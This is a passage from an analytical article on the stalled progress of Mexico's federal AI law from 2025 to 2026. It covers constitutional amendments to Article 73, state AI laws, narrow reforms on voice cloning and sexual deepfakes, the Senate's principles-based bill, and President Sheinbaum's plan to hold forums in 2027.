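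The later chapters, in Gaceta Parlamentaria's *Anexo II-1-2* (2025), go well beyond the EU model in places. A compensation fund would pay people harmed by AI when nobody could identify who was responsible or the responsible company had gone bankrupt. Developers would need a guardian's consent to train a model on a child's data, but compliance would be very hard to check for text and pictures collected from the web. The drafting looks hurried, since articles 67 and 69 create the same national alert system for children.

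Suppose a state hospital in Puebla buys software that reads X-rays. Jiménez's bill would require the hospital to assess the software's risks beforehand, enter it in a national register and put a trained person in charge of it. The system would have to keep records of its decisions for at least five years, and a human would have to make the final decision on complex diagnoses. These precautions are sensible, but Congress would be imposing them on a state's hospital. The bill is labelled a federal law, yet it gives state and municipal authorities a role in applying it. Monreal's amendment was meant to prevent a court fight over this sort of provision.

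The bill went to the Science, Technology and Innovation Committee, not to Constitutional Affairs. Later bills included a general AI law that Óscar Bautista, a Green deputy, proposed in September 2025 (Gaceta Parlamentaria, *Anexo II-3-1*, 2025), and a national law that Ruiz Ruiz, a Morena senator, proposed in February 2026 (*Ley Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2026).

### Why the amendment stalled

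Legislators agreed much more about giving Congress power over AI than about how it should use that power. Members of every large party had proposed similar amendments, and the governing coalition could have amended the Constitution without the opposition, so the lack of consensus usually given as the explanation cannot have been about the amendment itself. Monreal had once wanted to require a licence for every AI system, while Jiménez would have left most harmless systems unregulated.

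The government's reorganization, which Chambers and Partners suggested had delayed earlier bills, may also have contributed to the delay in 2025. It was hard to say which regulator a general law should put in charge until the IFT's successor opened that October, but this does not explain the delay in the months afterwards.

The rest is inference. Congress had amended the Constitution quickly for President Sheinbaum's initiatives, but the AI amendment was Monreal's own. In it he praises her as the only scientist president in the world, but there is no sign that she asked Congress to pass it. Without her backing, Monreal would have had to use some of his own influence to get it passed, and he seems to have had other priorities.

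The 180-day deadline may also have discouraged legislators. Approving the amendment would have committed Congress to writing a general law that its majority had not agreed on, while leaving the amendment in committee carried no penalty. The committee's chairman probably did not consider the amendment urgent if he was willing to sign a federal AI law without waiting for it.

The Senate was moving slowly too. Vocero reported that the chamber's AI commission, led by Rolando Zapata Bello of the PRI, planned to spend its second year studying the constitutional design for a general law. That year began in September 2025, more than six months after Monreal proposed his own design.

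According to Reyes, in *Morena Unveils Constitutional Reform to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, at least seven states had passed their own AI legislation by August 2026, when Jiménez proposed a constitutional amendment herself. They included the State of Mexico, the country's most populous, and Jalisco, a centre of its technology industry.

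## Deepfakes, cloned voices and the promised general law in 2026

Mexico's deputies passed two narrow AI reforms in spring 2026, one for performers whose voice or image AI reproduces and one against sexual deepfakes. They did not pass the broader law that Monreal had promoted since 2024. In July he promised to make AI a priority of the session that opened in September, but by early December President Sheinbaum was planning forums for 2027.

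### Monreal on deepfakes and elections

Monreal has said little in public about deepfakes in elections. The only example from the 2024 campaign is the Plaza de Armas column, if it is his, which briefly mentions democracy and AI-generated content. The published summaries of his February 2024 bill describe no rule on deepfakes, although Madero had proposed a ban three months earlier. In February 2026, a video made with AI was used to call for legislation. Any rule on deepfakes has to allow such videos when their makers disclose how they were made.

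Monreal made his clearest statement in *Regulación* (Monreal Ávila, 2026), published in the national newspaper El Universal on 13 July 2026. He grouped fake videos with digital fraud and manipulated political content, and wrote that the ability to alter images, voices and events poses unprecedented challenges for democracy. He argued that AI can become a tool of deception when nobody has to disclose where content comes from.

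That passage does not specify who would have to disclose it. Someone might clone a candidate's voice to tell voters that their polling station has moved. Requiring AI companies to mark their output would help if the forger used a commercial product that complied, and requiring disclosure from parties would help if a campaign had paid for the message. Neither rule would do much about an anonymous forger using free software, and the election could be over before a court ordered the message taken down.

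The timing was a problem too. Mexicans elect all 500 deputies on 6 June 2027. Article 105 of the Constitution requires electoral laws to be published at least 90 days before the electoral process begins, and the federal process normally begins in September of the year before the election. So the deadline for 2027 had passed about a month before Monreal's column appeared. A general duty to label AI content might still apply during the campaign, because it would not be an electoral law, but special rules for parties and candidates would probably come too late.

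### Two narrow reforms

The reform for performers, which Monreal defended, requires that they consent and be paid when AI reproduces their voice or image. It matters a great deal to dubbing actors, because Mexico records much of the Spanish dubbing heard across Latin America, and a studio with a few hours of an actor's recordings can now produce new lines without calling the actor back.

This rule is much more workable than the 2024 bill's consent requirement for training data. A studio that clones an actor's voice knows whose voice it is and usually already has a contract with the actor. The rule would be harder to apply to synthetic voices that merely resemble an actor's or that blend recordings of hundreds of people, because an individual would struggle to show that the system had reproduced their voice.

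The reform seems to have taken effect within months. El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026), published on 23 July, listed rules on cloning artists among those that companies already had to follow. The others covered services that Mexican companies offer in Europe and algorithms used to manage workers.

The second reform set criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes. Sharing intimate images of an adult without consent had been a federal crime since 2021, even if the image showed someone other than the person named. An offence written for deepfakes makes it harder for a defendant to argue that a fabricated picture is not an intimate image of the victim. The new penalties also needed the Senate's approval, so it is unclear whether they have taken effect. Each state has its own criminal code, and state prosecutors handle most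 sexual offences, so a federal penalty would not apply in every case.

Neither reform needed the constitutional amendment that Monreal had proposed in 2025, because Congress already had power over copyright, labour law and federal crimes. Each reform also addressed a specific harm with an identifiable victim. A general AI law falls outside Congress's existing powers and does not concern a specific harm or victim.

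### The Senate's general law

The general law under discussion in the Senate comes from the chamber's AI committee, led by Rolando Zapata Bello of the opposition PRI, not from Monreal. The Senate had announced such a law, but El Economista noted in July that the second half of the year had begun without it.

Zapata described his approach on 22 September at a round table held by the legal research institute of Mexico's National University. According to Navarrete Lezama (2026), in *Avanza ley de IA entre alertas por falta de una estrategia nacional*, he defended a flexible general law based on principles, with a governing structure that includes government, companies, academics and civil society. The law would require the state to publish a national AI strategy. It would also separate risky systems from those whose developers could regulate themselves, whereas Monreal's 2024 bill would have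 required a licence for both.

Critics of the Senate bill object that terms such as "cognitive manipulation" are vague. The objection is serious if the term defines a banned practice. Most people would call a chatbot manipulative if it pressured a lonely user into buying a subscription, but some would also apply the word to a video app that chooses the next clip to keep a teenager watching. The EU's ban on manipulation is narrower because it covers only techniques that materially distort a person's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

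Broad terms are part of the flexible design that Zapata defends, and there is a case for them because a list of today's techniques would soon be out of date. But they do more damage in a clause that carries a fine than in a statement of principles. Neither a company nor the official judging its product can tell from the words "cognitive manipulation" alone whether the product is legal.

At the round table, the deputy Hugo Luna Vázquez agreed that Mexico needed a general law but wanted a short one, a "flight plan", with the details left to reforms in health, education, finance and intellectual property. The two spring reforms already fit that model. Pablo Pruneda Gross, of the institute, also favoured general principles followed by rules for each sector. He thought Mexico had come late to the subject and should learn from Europe, the United States and China without copying them.

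Salma Jalife, president of the digital policy organization Centro México Digital, questioned regulating systems, models and algorithms before understanding them. She also warned that Mexico lacks the investment, infrastructure and skills to develop its own technology. Her first point applies better to rules about how models are built than to rules about their use. Congress doesn't need to know how screening software works to require an employer to explain why it rejected a job applicant. Her second point is harder for legislators to address, because a law that requires the government to publish a strategy can't make it fund a good one. Her colleague Alberto Farca argued that developing Mexican AI also depends on turning public records into usable data.

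### Monreal's promise of July 2026

Sheinbaum had opened the summer's debate. On 19 June, El Imparcial's *Sheinbaum plantea discutir el uso de inteligencia artificial y regulación de plataformas* (2026) reported her call for a broad discussion of AI, digital platforms and the role the state should play.

Members of Morena responded quickly. Claudia Rivera Vivanco, a deputy who had filed her own AI bill a few weeks earlier, asked the party's group to start work on a committee report, according to Cuarto Poder's *Morena se prepara para legislar sobre la Inteligencia Artificial*. Her bill set conditions on transparency, corruption and privacy. On 25 June, Gabriela Jiménez, Monreal's deputy coordinator, said that deputies were promoting a law to protect users and punish abuses without holding back the technology (Noe, 2026, *Morena impulsa ley de IA*).

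Monreal's July column supported the president's approach and argued for regulation in general terms. Citing his own book on an AI law for Mexico, he called regulation a compass more than a brake. He rejected the idea of having to choose between innovation and rules, and argued that the societies that gained most from past technological revolutions had built institutions that gave people certainty and protected their rights. He also warned that whoever controls data, algorithms and digital infrastructure has influence that was unthinkable a few decades ago.

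Much of this is persuasive, particularly his point that without transparency nobody can tell whether an automated decision discriminates. But certainty depends on what the rules are. A company deciding whether to launch a product in Mexico would want to know whether Monreal still favoured a licence for every AI system. A general argument for regulation is consistent with either that licence or Zapata's self-regulation.

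*Ricardo Monreal anuncia regulación de inteligencia artificial como prioridad legislativa* (Vázquez, 2026) reported that on 21 July Monreal said AI regulation could not be put off and promised to make it a priority of the next ordinary session. Vanguardia's *Aseguradoras, IA y feminicidio, prioridades en Diputados* (2026) listed a law on femicide and a reform of medical insurance as the other main subjects for the session opening on 1 September, besides the 2027 budget. El Imparcial's *Diputados alistan cinco reformas prioritarias para septiembre* (2026) listed five priority projects, including one on Indigenous peoples. Unlike the budget, AI regulation had no constitutional deadline.

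Monreal was blunter a week later, at a press conference on 28 July during a controversy over admissions to the National University, where he said, "I would say we are late". *Ricardo Monreal llama a acelerar la regulación de la inteligencia artificial* (Díaz, 2026) reported that he acknowledged that several AI initiatives, including one of his own, had failed to advance. He hoped the debate could start in September.

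### Jiménez's amendment and the state laws

On 6 August, Jiménez returned to the constitutional problem by filing an amendment with the Permanent Commission. As quoted in Vanguardia, it would let Congress pass laws on "the use and implementation" of AI systems. Noe (2026) reported in *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* that it would change clause XVII of Article 73, the clause Monreal had chosen in February 2025.

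Her amendment, like Eruviel Ávila's of 2025, names the use of AI, which suits services run by the states better than Monreal's wording did. She had also changed course, since she proposed a federal AI bill in April 2025 without waiting for an amendment.

Jiménez warned that without a federal power Mexico could end up with 32 separate regimes, one for each state and one for Mexico City. El Imparcial's *La inteligencia artificial avanza más rápido que las leyes en México* (2026), published the day after she filed, reported about 200 state AI initiatives, of which local congresses had approved 39. Only two states had defined AI, which makes it difficult to compare state laws or to know whether an offence committed "with artificial intelligence" in one state would count as one in another.

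Reyes's August count of at least seven states with their own AI legislation is a better indication of how many had gone far in regulating AI than the 39 approvals, which do not amount to 39 AI laws. Even so, if a federal law passed in 2027, many states would already have their own rules, and some would have to rewrite them.

The states' powers are also in dispute. In the north-central state of San Luis Potosí, the lawyer Jorge Chessal warned that the local congress had no authority to set penalties for AI, according to Pulso San Luis' *Congreso debe tener cautela con ley contra la IA* (2026). His view is hard to reconcile with the powers that Article 124 reserves to the states, unless the penalty touches a federal subject such as telecommunications. If courts agreed with Chessal about the states and with Monreal about Congress, nobody in Mexico could pass a general AI law. An express power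 in Article 73 would at least settle whether Congress could pass one.

### September to December 2026

The session in which Monreal had promised to take up AI opened with more calls for debate. On 14 September, Tribuna's *Claudia Sheinbaum plantea debate nacional para regular el uso de la IA* (2026) reported that President Sheinbaum wanted a national discussion of regulation. The same day, La República's *Cámara de Diputados de México reconoció regulación de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) reported that one party's group in the Chamber would support her call once the constitutional reform had passed. Uribe's *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo* (2026) reported that ten days later Sheinbaum spoke against banning AI in Mexico and asked for experts and citizens to take part in the debate.

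At that point a general law before the end of 2026 still looked possible, and Navarrete Lezama's September report described Congress as heading for one. In October the deputies were instead preparing to create an AI committee, according to Castellanos (2026) in *Diputados alistan comisión para regular el uso de inteligencia artificial*. The new committee could help, because the existing proposals were spread over different committees. But it would have to organize itself before it could report on anything, and the session was already more than a month old.

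On 24 November, the Mexican Academy of Communication announced that it had made 58 proposals on a Senate AI bill, written with 12 academics. Quadratín's *Presentó AMDC 58 propuestas al Senado para fortalecer ley sobre IA* (2026) does not name the bill's sponsor, though Zapata's is the most likely candidate. The academy had also joined a discussion of another bill, which the deputies Patricia Mercado and Mariana Benítez were still preparing in the last weeks of a session in which legislators were supposed to finish one.

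On 3 December Sheinbaum called regulation "indispensable" and said that forums with specialists and legislators would begin in 2027, according to Gutierrez's *Sheinbaum considera indispensable regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026). Zócalo's *Aplaza Sheinbaum a 2027 foros para regular la inteligencia artificial en México* (2026) treated this as a postponement because she had been calling for regulation since earlier in the year.

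Castillo Vázquez (2026), in *México no puede quedarse atrás en la regulación de la IA*, quotes her as wanting a discussion so that Mexico neither makes a mistake in regulating AI nor is left vulnerable to it. The forums would cover education, business, public services and data centres, among other subjects. She had also asked a recent visitor from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for the company's views on regulation, and described it as a company with open software. ChatGPT's software is not open, so regulators cannot inspect the model without OpenAI's cooperation.

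By 5 December there was no news of a committee report or a vote on a general AI law, or on any of the amendments to Article 73. The session was due to end on 15 December. The next one runs from 1 February to 30 April 2027, in the middle of the election campaign, and the deputies' term ends on 31 August. To pass a general law before then, Congress would have to hold the forums, amend the Constitution with the approval of 17 state legislatures, and then agree on the law itself. Monreal and Jiménez will leave the Chamber in August unless they are re-elected, while Zapata and the other senators have until 2030 to pass their bill.
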